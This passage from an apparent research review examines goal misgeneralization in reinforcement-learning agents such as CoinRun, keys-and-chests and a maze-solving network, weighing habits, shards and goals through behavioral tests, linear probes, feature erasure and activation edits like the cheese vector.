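If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose A over B 73 percent of the time, B over C 73 percent of the time, and A over C 88 percent of the time. No set of scores could produce an agent that usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A. The condition is a version of the standard requirement that preferences not form a cycle, adapted to agents that don't always make the same choice.

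The 24 scores correctly predicted 89.73 percent of the preferences that Brown and Young left out of the fitting. They could easily have fitted badly, since they stood in for 276 separate preferences. The figure is an average over a larger set of about 298 agents, including agents trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, and it excludes pairs where the agent chose the two objects almost equally often.

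The result is evidence against erratic behavior in new situations, but not against habits, because a simple mechanism with no goals would be just as consistent. Suppose each feature of an object pulls the agent toward it with a fixed strength, say 2 for a cross, 1 for a ring, 0.5 for red and 0 for blue. The total pull is 2 for a blue cross and 1.5 for a red ring. If the formula turns these totals into odds, the agent will choose the blue cross 62 percent of the time, and its choices will be perfectly Boltzmann-rational.

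Brown and Young's data allow a rough check of how much of the agents' behavior such a mechanism could explain. They calculated the mismatch between the observed choices, including how often an agent reached neither object, and the best predictions of different models. Treating all outcomes as equally likely gave a mismatch of 0.368. Giving each agent its own score for every object reduced this to 0.092, the lowest mismatch possible for any Boltzmann-rational description. Giving each agent a score only for each color and each shape, and adding the two, reduced it to 0.125. Simple pulls toward colors and shapes therefore achieve about 88 percent of the improvement that separate scores for every object achieve.

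Visual salience, or how much a feature stands out to the network, seems to explain much of the ranking. Shapes influenced the agents more than colors did. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, the color of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross went for other crosses more than for other red things, but one trained on a red diamond went for red things more than for diamonds.

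Training history also mattered, so a fixed ranking of which features stand out wouldn't be enough to explain the agents' preferences. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favored blue things and diamonds afterward. Another agent, trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross, came to value red more but developed a much weaker attraction to crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. Brown and Young compare this to blocking in animal conditioning, where an animal that already has a reliable signal for food learns little about a second signal that accompanies it. The agents' preferences therefore depended on both how noticeable a feature was and whether they still needed it to get reward.

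This pattern fits learned habits well, since blocking is a standard finding about simple associations. It is also compatible with the agents having goals, because it could explain how they acquired them. A better way to separate the two explanations would be to make a preferred object fainter or smaller at test time, while checking that the agent can still find it when it is alone in the maze. An agent that ranks objects by how much it values them should make about the same choices as before, while one drawn to whatever stands out most should start choosing the other object.

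These experiments support only limited conclusions about networks in general. Brown and Young's agents mostly favored shape, while Langosco and colleagues' agent favored color, so neither preference is universal. Brown and Young also trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that the large number of related agents partly makes up for this, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that retraining any one agent could change its ranking.

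### Combining the tests

Goodman describes an experiment with mice that shows why a single test can mislead. After extensive training, the mice kept running for food that the experimenters had made unpleasant, so they seemed to be acting from habit. But when they started from the opposite arm of the maze, devaluing the food made them less likely to repeat the turn they had learned. Testing them only from the usual arm would not have shown that they were still sensitive to the food's value.

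Keys and chests would be a good game for combining tests, because researchers can move, fade and remove keys separately from chests. The three main explanations for why the agent collects surplus keys are that it wants chests but has misjudged how many keys it needs, that it wants keys for themselves, or that it has a habit of approaching keys. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Change to the game | Wants chests | Wants keys | Has a habit of approaching keys |
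|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all the chests | Stops collecting keys | Keeps collecting them | Keeps collecting them |
| Add walls so that the path to a key is longer but the key looks as close | Goes only if the key seems worth the delay to a chest | Goes less often as the path gets longer | Keeps trying, and may run into walls |
| Make one key fainter but still easy to find when alone | No change | No change | Approaches the fainter key less |
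| Teach the agent, from one step away, that touching a key brings a penalty | Fetches a key only if a chest is worth the penalty | Stops setting out for keys | Still sets out, and may stop beside the key |

The last change is the closest equivalent to devaluation. It requires brief extra training, because a network with fixed weights can't learn during the test that keys now bring a penalty. The agent would start each practice game next to a key, so it would never practice avoiding one from across the maze. As with the rats, a comparison agent should receive the same penalties at times unrelated to keys. You would then freeze both networks and start them far from any key, in familiar and new mazes.

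If the agent learned to avoid keys right next to it but still set out for distant keys as often as the comparison agent did, that would be strong evidence of a habit. If it stopped setting out, that would be evidence of a goal, but weaker, because the same weights process pictures of near and distant keys. Learning to avoid a key one step away could therefore also weaken the agent's response to keys across the maze, even if it had never represented getting a key as an outcome. Penalizing only one of two key colors would show whether the change was specific to that color, but a habit tied to that color could change in the same way.

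## Whether the agent perceives the target it ignores

The tests with keys and chests assume that the agent can see the objects it ignores. That assumption was wrong in the gem-and-line game, where the network often couldn't see the line, and it may also be wrong in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues write that an agent "might not recognize the coin" once it has moved.

### Three ways to ignore a coin

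An agent could run past a coin for any of these reasons:

- The network doesn't encode the coin, so nothing in its later layers distinguishes a coin from the background or from other objects.
- The network encodes the coin, but its choice of moves doesn't depend on that information.
- The coin has a weak effect on the agent's moves, but the pull toward the right-hand end usually outweighs it.

A visible coin changes the network's input, so the question is whether the network keeps information about the coin in a form it could use.

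Agents of all three kinds would behave much the same, but they call for different descriptions. A network that doesn't perceive the coin might have the goal of reaching the right-hand end, but you can't say it prefers the end to the coin. If the coin attracts the agent only weakly, the agent does have something like a preference, and a shard theorist could reasonably speak of a weak coin shard. If the network encodes the coin but doesn't use it, a realist about goals would find a representation of the intended target that doesn't influence what the agent does.

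If the agent can't detect the coin, CoinRun may also not be an example of goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues require the agent to be capable of the intended task, at least after a little tuning. They say that their flight-booking assistant isn't capable of choosing flights by a feature it doesn't have. By that standard, an agent with no way of detecting coins isn't capable of seeking them, so it fails for lack of capability. This is less clear for a neural network, because a little tuning might create the missing detector.

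Langosco and colleagues use the agent's failure in the contrast experiment as their example of a capability failure, and it is also a failure of perception. Changing the contrast interferes with everything the agent sees, including the obstacles, but an agent blind only to coins would keep all its other skills and still look purposeful.

### What the critic's estimates show

The comparison of 950 CoinRun images is good evidence that coins matter little to the critic. But it compared averages, which could hide an effect if coins raised the critic's estimate in some images and lowered it in others. It therefore also helps to follow a single run, as members of the original team did in a post about the experiments (jbkjr and Langosco (2021), *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*). They thought it plausible but not certain that the estimate reacted to the coin. The estimate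 rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall.

In Langosco and colleagues' importance maps for the critic, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but they caution that the coin might still be somewhat important to the critic's estimate. The maps don't contradict the comparison of images, because they measure the effect of tiny changes to the pixels, while removing a coin is a large change, and the network may respond quite differently to the two.

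Both results are about the critic, which doesn't choose the moves. The actor and critic share the convolutional layers, which process the image, and then split into separate branches. If the critic responds to coins, the shared layers must encode them. The actor might respond to coins even if the critic doesn't, because it could use information from those layers that the critic doesn't use.

### What a CoinRun network detects

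The best evidence that such a network can encode coins comes from *Understanding RL Vision*, which examined a network trained on the original game for around 2 billion steps. The researchers focused on the third of its five convolutional layers, where features were easiest to interpret. They ran a few thousand images through the network, reduced that layer's activity to a small number of recurring patterns, and looked at which parts of the images activated each pattern most strongly. One pattern responded strongly to coins, and others responded to buzzsaws, boxes and various kinds of wall.

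The coin pattern also seems to have affected the critic. In this version of the game, the critic's estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will complete the level. The estimate once jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. The shape was next to a wall, as a real coin would have been.

Jbkjr and Langosco then tested the same network on levels with the coin moved. It ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, as their own agents had. So a network can have a coin detector and still run past coins. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation that the agent doesn't see the coin, at least for this network.

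The agent may not perceive coins in unfamiliar places. When jbkjr and Langosco repeated the analysis of the network's features on levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer contributed to the critic's estimate. Several features now responded to coins, but often to coins together with buzzsaws or colored ground, and none seemed to detect coins independently of their surroundings. jbkjr and Langosco considered these results somewhat inconclusive.

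In the discussion of the post, Jacob Hilton, the main contributor to *Understanding RL Vision*, pointed out some problems with the analysis. The network had learned the original game, but the altered levels came from a later version, which lacks the two gray squares that show the character's speed. Their absence could matter a lot, because the coin pattern also responds strongly to one of those squares when the character is running right at full speed. The analysis also used the altered levels to select the most important patterns, so it might have left out a coin pattern that had a weaker effect there.

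Hilton also gave two possible reasons why a moved coin might affect the critic's output less. The early layers might respond to it less, or they might respond as usual while the later layers give that response less weight. Hilton guessed that both were happening.

The second reason is especially plausible for coins behind the agent. The character is always in the middle of the picture and the coin was always ahead of it during training, so no training image had a coin in the left half. A convolutional layer applies the same detectors everywhere, so it could probably detect a coin there anyway. But the later layers have separate weights for each part of the picture, and the weights for the left half would never have been trained to respond to a coin.

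Armstrong and colleagues show an agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. The agent could go no farther right, so even a weak attraction to the coin should have had a chance to affect its behavior. But the picture is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks, because the agent had learned from levels with the coin at the right-hand end and had little or no experience of coins on its left. It may have been indifferent to the coin or unable to recognize it in that position. After retraining, their agent went back for the coin in the same situation.

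Networks of this general kind can learn to respond to coins in places where they have never seen one. Shah and colleagues trained agents on levels with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent, and these agents then collected coins anywhere in the level. The original agents therefore probably ignored the coin because their training didn't require them to respond to it, not because they couldn't learn to see it.

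### Comparing the agent with a blind one

You can look for a weak effect by comparing the agent with one that can't see the coin. Three groups have tried versions of this comparison and disagree about the result.

Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy that treated the coin as invisible would hit it by accident. Their agent missed the coin less often than this policy would have, even when it had trained only on levels with the coin at the end. If the two policies were otherwise equally skilled, seeing the coin must have changed the agent's behavior.

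Armstrong and colleagues' agent beat their mindless baseline by 3.63 percentage points, which is almost certainly too large a gap to be due to chance over 50,000 levels. But the baseline differs from the agent in more than its inability to see coins. It is worse at surviving, so it never reaches some coins, but it also jumps more, which might help it hit coins that a more efficient runner would miss. The gap is therefore compatible with the agent being attracted to coins or not.

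Shah and colleagues made the cleanest comparison. They tested the same agents with and without a visible coin, so skill at staying alive was the same in both conditions. Making the coin invisible hardly changed the agents' reward. The results are averages over ten agents, each tested on 1,000 levels, so chance alone could produce a difference of about one percentage point. The comparison could have missed an effect of that size, but not a strong attraction to the coin.

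This answer may differ from Langosco and colleagues' because the two groups trained different kinds of network. Seeing the coin probably has little effect on these agents, though in some of them the effect may not be zero.

A small effect wouldn't necessarily mean the agent was attracted to the coin, either. Some of the patterns that jbkjr and Langosco found responded to both coins and buzzsaws. An agent whose network partly confused the two might jump when it saw a coin, which could make it more or less likely to touch the coin.

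Brown and Young's maze agents show how to measure an agent's attraction to an object it usually passes over. If one object's score is 2 points below another's, their formula predicts that the agent will choose the lower-scoring object about 12 percent of the time. Someone who watched only a few runs might conclude that the agent couldn't see that object. Pairing it with a less attractive one would reveal the attraction.

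In CoinRun, you could do this with a level that splits into an upper and a lower path of equal length and difficulty, both leading to the right-hand end, with a coin on one of them. Going for the coin would not make the agent's route longer or harder, and the coin would stay ahead of the agent, where coins appeared in training. If the agent took the path with the coin more than half the time, whether the coin was on the upper or the lower path, the coin must have some influence on its choice.

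### Failures of recognition and failures of decision

An agent that picks its moves from an image has to extract information from the image and then act on it. Either step can go wrong. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much each step costs. They divide the network into an encoder, which turns the image into a list of features, and a head, which turns the features into moves. They then define:

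- recognition regret = the best possible score − the best score any head could get with this encoder
- decision regret = the best score any head could get with this encoder − the agent's actual score

In the worked example, the best possible score is 4.263. With an encoder that sometimes misidentifies the situation, even the best head scores only 3.992. If the head also acts at random 10 percent of the time, the score falls to 3.680. Recognition errors therefore lower the score by 0.271, and decision errors lower it by a further 0.312.

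To apply this to an agent in a new environment, they freeze its encoder and retrain only the head there. They then compare this agent with the original and with one trained entirely in the new environment.

The experiment used small mazes with a locked door in one of three places. During training, the color of the door and its key revealed where the door was, but in the test both were always gray. One agent saw the mazes normally. Another saw false doors as well as the real one, so it could rely only on color. Both did very well in training but badly in the test, where they lost 0.91 and 0.84 out of a possible 1.

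Decision accounted for 0.65 of the loss and recognition for 0.26 in the agent that saw normally, compared with 0.23 and 0.61 in the agent that saw false doors. The agents' scores don't show this difference, and the two problems need different remedies. Hüyük and colleagues suggest teaching the first kind of agent to ignore irrelevant features and pushing the second kind to extract the features it needs.

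The label "goal misgeneralization" can cover both pursuing the wrong target and failing to recognize the right one. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) describes a network that plays the video game Minecraft. When the researchers placed a villager in brown clothes under some tree leaves and made it stand still, the network attacked the villager and often killed it. They call this goal misgeneralization but also say that the network mistook the villager for a tree. If so, the network was still targeting trees, and its recognition of them failed.

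The same procedure could settle much of the question about CoinRun. You would freeze the convolutional layers of an agent that ignores coins, then retrain the later layers on levels with the coin in random places. If the agent soon collected nearly as many coins as one retrained in full, its convolutional layers must already have encoded coins well enough for the later layers to use. You would also need to repeat the test with untrained convolutional layers, because even random layers preserve a lot of information about an image.

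Armstrong and colleagues' brief retraining doesn't establish whether the agent could already detect the coin. The agent improved quickly, which suggests that it already had a usable coin detector. But Armstrong and colleagues don't report freezing any layers, so the agent may have developed or improved a detector during the extra 100,000 steps.

### What a linear probe could show

A more direct way to find out whether a network encodes coins is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's activations as input. You would record the activations h for thousands of images, label each image by whether it contains a coin, and find weights w and a constant b such that w·h + b is positive when there is a coin and negative when there isn't. You would then test the probe on images it hadn't seen.

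In ordinary levels, the coin is always next to a long wall, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the wall. The set of images would therefore have to include some with only the coin and some with only the wall. If the probe failed, the network might still encode coins in a way that a simple weighted sum can't read. If it succeeded, the information would be present, but the agent might not use it, because the probe is a separate classifier that the researcher trains and can pick up information that the rest of the network ignores.

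The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes a small experiment that illustrates the problem. Two agents had to reach different goals through three corridors without colliding, and neither could see the other's assigned goal. A probe predicted, from one agent's activations, which corridor its partner was heading for. It scored 0.344 out of 1 at the start, no better than chance, but 0.903 by the fifth step. The experimenter then added the probe's direction for a particular corridor to the activations, which should have made the agent act as though its partner were going there. This slightly changed the probabilities of the agent's next move, but not its overall behavior.

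The agent may not have been using the information, but the post favors the explanation that the policy reads it from a different direction in the activations. A failed intervention is therefore also ambiguous, unless you have another reason to think it changed the right thing.

### Erasing a feature

The researchers behind *Understanding RL Vision* did get an intervention to work, on hazards. If v is the direction in the activations that corresponds to buzzsaws, you can erase it by replacing the activations h with

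h − ((v·h) / (v·v)) v.

Erasing a direction v removes the part of the activity that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. With the buzzsaw direction erased by editing the next layer's weights, the network failed 12.76 percent of 10,000 test levels because of buzzsaws, up from 0.37 percent, while its other failures hardly changed. Erasing the direction for enemies moving left raised failures caused by those enemies from 0.16 to 4.69 percent.

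These results show that the network used both features to choose its moves. But the erasure was incomplete. The original network failed 32.20 percent of levels because of buzzsaws when they were made invisible in the game, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them. If erasing a coin feature did not change an agent's behavior, the agent might still be responding to coins through another feature. Hiding the coin in the image avoids this problem because it removes every trace of the coin.

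*Saliency as causality*, an unfinished article about another CoinRun agent, describes swapping the network's feature for buzzsaws with its feature for boxes, which are safe to land on. Whenever the network's activity moved in the buzzsaw direction, the researchers moved it in the box direction instead. The agent reportedly jumped onto buzzsaws much more often, but the article gives no figures.

The table shows what each possibility predicts for an agent on levels where the coin has been moved, assuming the probe and the erasure work as intended.

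| | Probe for the coin | Hide the coin in the image | Erase the coin feature | Retrain only the later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network doesn't encode the coin | Fails | No change | Nothing to erase | Little improvement |
| It encodes the coin but doesn't use it | Succeeds | No change | No change | Large improvement |
| The coin has a weak pull | Succeeds | Slightly fewer coins | Slightly fewer coins | Large improvement |

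No published study seems to have probed a misgeneralizing CoinRun actor for the coin or erased the coin from its activations. *Understanding RL Vision* reports edits only for buzzsaws and enemies. Hilton pointed out in the 2021 discussion that trained weights are available for both versions of the game, so researchers could start such a study from those networks.

An even simpler experiment would show the actor pairs of images that are identical except for the coin and compare the probabilities the actor gives to each move. This would detect an effect too weak to change where the agent ends up, and it could show whether the effect depends on the coin being ahead of the agent or next to a wall. Researchers have already gone much further with a maze-solving network. They found channels that track the cheese and altered them to see whether the agent would change course.

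## Experiments on the insides of one maze-solving network

The maze-solving network is one of fifteen that Langosco and colleagues trained, each with the cheese confined to a top-right region of a different size. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies the one trained with a five-by-five region. This network goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the top right in others. Turner supervised the work, so the team began by expecting, as shard theorists do, that the network would have several goals that depend on context.

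The network has 3.5 million weights, 15 convolutional layers and no memory. It receives a 64-by-64 image of a maze in which the agent, drawn as a mouse, starts at the bottom left. It outputs probabilities for moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes, and each game ended when the mouse reached the cheese.

### Choices at a fork

In many mazes the cheese is on the way to the top-right corner, so the agent's route doesn't show which of the two attracts it. Mini and colleagues therefore ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the path to the cheese diverged from the path to the corner and the cheese lay outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes.

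They then tried to predict which mazes those were, using logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and turns the total into a probability. Of eleven measurements, three proved useful and stable:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner;
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese.

The agent was less likely to get the cheese when any of these was larger. Together they predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 percent of mazes, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that the agent would get the cheese. The agent's choice therefore depends partly on the layout of the maze.

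The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese matters most to the dispute. Suppose the cheese is ten steps from the fork in two mazes. In one, the path doubles back, so the cheese is just behind a wall, two squares from the fork in a straight line. In the other, it is eight squares away. A pure planner, which values the cheese and discounts it for delay, should treat the two mazes alike, because the walk is ten steps in both. If the agent goes for the cheese more often in the first maze, how close the cheese looks must be affecting its choice. This is plausible under shard theory, because moves toward the cheese mostly earned reward in training when the cheese was nearby. According to the team's first report, a blog post also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner had proposed looking for this effect before the project began.

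The effect is hard to isolate because the two distances from the fork to the cheese are closely correlated (0.886). When measurements are this correlated, a regression can divide the effect between them almost arbitrarily, or even give one the wrong sign. A reader of the post raised this problem, and the team checked for it by repeating the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data and on 200 random subsets of the measurements. The coefficients for both distances kept their signs throughout. The apparent effect of a fourth factor in the original post, the distance from the fork to the corner, turned out to be a statistical artifact.

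A factor can have a stable sign but a small effect. Removing the distance from the cheese to the corner lowers the regression's accuracy from 82.4 to 75.9 percent, but removing the number of steps lowers it only to 81.9 percent, and removing the straight-line distance from the fork only to 81.7 percent. In a second batch of 10,000 mazes, the straight-line distance from the fork added nothing in some regressions. Mini and colleagues also ran the regression on the networks trained with regions from three-by-three to fifteen-by-fifteen. More steps to the cheese made the agent less likely to get it in all thirteen networks. A longer straight-line distance from the fork did so in nine, had no effect in three and had the opposite effect in one. These regressions used only about 550 mazes each, so some of the variation is probably noise.

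The main text of the paper says that being close to the cheese on the screen activates the network's pursuit of it. The appendix is more cautious, which seems right. Even a solid effect would be evidence only against a planner that measures routes exactly. A planner that estimated routes roughly might use straight-line distance as a clue.

The evidence that the number of steps matters is better because it includes an experiment. The team edited a maze by hand to lengthen the route to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances. The agent became far less likely to set out for the cheese.

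The distance from the cheese to the corner is the strongest of the three predictors, but it doesn't clearly favor either goals or heuristics. The post shows one maze where the agent makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner and another where it won't make a two-square detour for cheese farther away. An agent that cared only about the cheese and the delay wouldn't do this, but one that also valued being near the top right might, because a detour near the corner keeps it close to there.

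In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) tested one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks in a few hand-picked positions. At a junction where left, but not up, led toward the top-right corner, the network gave a 96 percent probability to going left, as you would expect of an agent heading for the corner. When they placed the mouse in the corner and the cheese elsewhere, the network had less than a 10 percent chance of moving toward the cheese. An agent with the two-stage goal "go to the top right, then find the cheese" should have set out for it. Each result comes from a single maze, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

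### Channels that track the cheese

A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids called channels, each showing how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place in the image. About halfway through, the maze network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. In channel 55, the numbers are positive where the cheese is and mostly negative elsewhere. When the researchers moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. Inspecting the channels by eye, they found eleven that behaved this way.

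That alone doesn't show that the network uses the channels to choose its moves. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, trained a different network on the maze game and used linear probes to detect whether there was cheese on one square. The probes were almost perfect at most stages of the network, including the first layer. So the network Mini and colleagues studied isn't the only one that tracks cheese, but a successful probe at the first layer shows little more than that the cheese is visible in the picture.

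Mini and colleagues tested whether the channels matter by swapping activations between mazes:

1. Run the network on one maze and note its most probable move at the fork.
2. Run it on a different maze and save the values of the eleven channels.
3. Run it on the first maze again, but replace the eleven channels with the saved values and let the later layers continue from there.

If the channels convey only the location of the cheese, replacing their values with those from another maze should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. If the cheese is somewhere else in the other maze, the swap should make the agent act as though the cheese had moved there. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable move in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's choice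 mainly by conveying the location of the cheese, but they also convey something else.

A second measurement is less favorable. The researchers averaged the change in the agent's move probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes and compared the eleven channels with eleven others chosen at random.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
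| Eleven others | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels have a larger effect when the cheese is in a different place. But with the cheese in the same place, the swap still has 70 percent of that effect, when it should have almost none. Mini and colleagues concede that the result is weaker than they expected. They suggest that they may have picked channels that strongly influence moves in general, and that averaging hides large changes at a few important squares. The second explanation is reasonable. On most squares the right move is the same whether the agent is heading for the cheese or the corner, so the figures for forks are probably more informative.

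### Redirecting the agent

In the most striking experiment, Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position corresponding to a chosen square of the maze, and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. In many mazes, the mouse then ignored the real cheese and went to the chosen square, which contained no cheese.

This often fails, and it gets less reliable the farther a square is from the agent's usual path from the bottom left to the top right. One of the researchers guessed that in the largest mazes, editing all eleven channels would succeed about 50 percent of the time for the top left and 14 percent for the bottom right.

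For a more careful measure, the team took the shortest path to each square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the n moves along it:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

They call this the normalized path probability. It makes short and long paths comparable, but it isn't a success rate. An agent with a 90 percent chance of making the right move at each of ten squares has a normalized path probability of 0.9, but only a 35 percent chance of walking the whole path without a mistake.

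In 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, the average over all squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. On a ten-step path, that difference would roughly double the chance of reaching the square without a wrong turn, from 1.3 to 2.6 percent. The measure does not count walks that reach the square after a few wrong turns. But the averages include squares on the route to the top right, which the agent would tend to visit without any edit. The researchers therefore compared the edited network with the original, and found that editing raised the probability of reaching a square at every distance from the usual path.

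Real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits did, so the network must have other ways of responding to cheese. But even real cheese attracts the agent less when it is far from the top right corner. When the researchers swapped in activations from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right anyway, much as it often ignores real cheese in the bottom right. So many of the failures probably come from the network's weak response to targets far from the top right, and only some from the crudeness of the edit.

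### Whether the cheese vector removes perception or motivation

The team had earlier found a way to make the agent ignore cheese. They recorded the activations halfway through the network for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it, then subtracted the second set from the first. They called the difference the "cheese vector" and subtracted it from the network's activations at every step in that maze.

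The researchers calculated the vector with the mouse at its starting square but used it wherever the mouse went, so it wasn't obvious that subtracting it would cancel out the cheese. Across 100 mazes, subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the fork. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's behavior incoherent, so the vector doesn't work just by disrupting the network.

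Subtracting the vector could make the agent unable to see the cheese or make it stop wanting the cheese. Most of the evidence favors the first:

- In many mazes, the agent behaves just as it does when there is no cheese.
- A vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. A general desire for cheese shouldn't depend on where the cheese is.
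- Adding the vector has no effect. An agent that already sees the cheese gains nothing from a second signal that it is there, whereas a stronger desire for cheese should make the agent pursue it more often.

However, in at least one maze, subtracting the vector and hiding the cheese lead to different behavior, so blindness to the cheese is a good approximation of the subtraction's effect but not a complete explanation.

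A commenter on the original post pointed out that the same subtraction, applied to the image's pixels, would erase the cheese. The commenter expected the subtraction to work at any layer where the network is still processing the image, and to stop working where the network starts planning its moves. Repeating it at each layer would therefore help to locate the boundary between perception and planning, if there is a clean one.

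The researchers also made a "top-right vector" by altering a maze so that a path led to the extreme top-right square, then subtracting the original maze's activations from the altered maze's. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to. They suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner and that the vector raises this priority. An effect on perception could explain the result at least as well. Adding the vector may signal to later layers that there is an open path to the corner, while subtracting it may have no effect because there was no such path to remove.

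Another commenter asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, when it could simply encode a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that information about the cheese's location is part of what draws the agent to it, and that any motivation must ultimately consist of parts that don't look like motivation. The commenter accepted this but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more intelligent agent, which might respond to a false belief with an unexpected plan.

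The reply is partly fair, since a desire to reach the cheese has to use information about where the cheese is. But the edits change only that information, not whatever makes the later layers send the mouse toward the marked place rather than away from it. To show that they had found the desire, researchers would need a different kind of edit, such as one that made the mouse avoid cheese it could still see.

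### Channels that signal a direction

A follow-up from July 2023, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, looked for the fault nearer the output of the same network. It compared mazes that differed by a single wall, which changed the first move toward the cheese. In the last convolutional layer, the activations of channel 121 summed to more than 35 when the way to the cheese was up, and to less than 11 otherwise. Channel 73 signaled right in the same way, and several other channels seemed to signal one or two directions.

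At forks where channel 121 was strongly active, with a total activation above 30, the path to the cheese led up in 99.5 percent of cases when the cheese was in the training region, but in only 39.1 percent when it was elsewhere. In the other 60.9 percent, the path up led to the corner. Up was still the agent's most likely move in 95.1 percent of cases with the cheese outside the training region. The later layers respond to the signal as they did in training, when it reliably pointed to the cheese, although it now more often points to the corner. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because forks in the training-like mazes tend to be closer to both the cheese and the corner.

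Setting channel 121 to zero in 1,000 smaller mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner raised the share in which the agent found the cheese from 40 to 52 percent. This is good evidence that the channel makes the agent go up. It is weaker evidence that the channel causes the misgeneralization, because the agent seldom needs to go up when the cheese is in the bottom right, so suppressing almost any tendency to go up might help.

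The channel also seems to be too late in the network to explain the agent's choice. If "up" sometimes means the cheese and sometimes the corner, much of the choice between them has already happened by that layer. The author hypothesizes that many components each push for a move, some toward the cheese and some toward the corner, and that the final layers add up the pushes. One possible reason is that the agent learned to go to the corner first and the cheese second, and training stopped improving it before the older tendency disappeared. The author calls this a wild guess, but researchers could test it by examining copies of the network saved during training.

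### A goal, competing shards or a visual attractor

Someone who thinks the network represents a goal can cite the redirected mouse as evidence. The researchers changed where it was going without changing its ability to get there, and it followed the corridors to a square that had never contained a reward. So this network's objective and skills can be separated at least partly, which critics of that distinction had doubted. The eleven channels also meet the realists' basic requirement for a goal, which is an internal structure that represents a target and causes behavior.

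They don't meet the stricter requirements. The experiments don't show that the network predicts where its moves will lead, which Ngo and colleagues' definition requires. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of a network that does plan, lists this work among studies that find what a network represents without analyzing the algorithm it has learned. Channel 55 is also a weak example of a goal slot, because it can only pass a target's location to the later layers, and it works poorly for much of the maze.

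An odder problem for this reading is that the channels track the cheese, which the agent was supposed to pursue. Mini and colleagues found no comparable channels for the top-right corner, so the best-understood goal in the network is the intended one. The agent's tendency to head for the corner, which causes the misgeneralization, remains largely unexplained.

Turner thinks the network contains a cheese shard and a top-right shard, each made of smaller parts. For example, channels 55 and 42 both track the cheese, but editing channel 42 affects the agent only in certain parts of the maze. In one maze, the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, and got both effects without interference, as you would expect if the pulls toward the cheese and the top right were separate.

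An agent with one goal that valued both the cheese and the corner would also head for the corner if you hid the cheese. The shard reading has a clear advantage only if how strongly the cheese attracts the agent depends on something that shouldn't matter to a planner. The main candidate is the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which is also the least certain of the three predictors. Researchers could settle this by editing hundreds of mazes to change that distance but not the number of steps to the cheese, and measuring the probability of each move at the fork.

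Neither description is complete, because the agent sometimes goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. The original post says that its goals are "richer" than a combination of those two. That may be true, but this behavior could also be a sign that describing the agent in terms of goals stops working in some mazes.

On the simplest reading, the network has learned to move toward a certain kind of bright patch, and the edit to channel 55 makes it detect one that isn't there. This reading fits the cheese vector results very well, since subtracting the vector usually has the same effect as hiding the patch. It also explains why the cheese attracts the mouse most strongly at close range, and why changing one activation is enough to redirect the mouse.

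The attractor explanation doesn't account well for how the agent handles walls. A mouse drawn straight toward a patch would get stuck in dead ends, and the length of the route wouldn't affect it. This agent finds its way through unfamiliar mazes, and it is less likely to pursue cheese when the route is longer, even if the straight-line distance is the same. You could repair the explanation by supposing that the attraction spreads only through open corridors and weakens with each step. But then the network would be computing something like route length, and the attractor would be hard to distinguish from a goal.

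The results are strong evidence against the network always heading for a single fixed destination or following simple rules about the nearest few squares. They support the claim that it represents and uses the location of a target, and that it has a separate tendency to go to the top right. They don't show whether one set of values or several competing influences determines which prevails.

### Other networks

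Mini and colleagues conclude that policy networks in general may be well understood as pursuing several goals that depend on context. Their evidence for this general claim is thin. The regressions on other networks give some support, but those networks all had the same design and played the same game. Nearly all the published work on the channels and vectors concerns the network trained with the five-by-five region. Turner has said, without giving figures, that the cheese vector works much the same way in networks trained with other regions.

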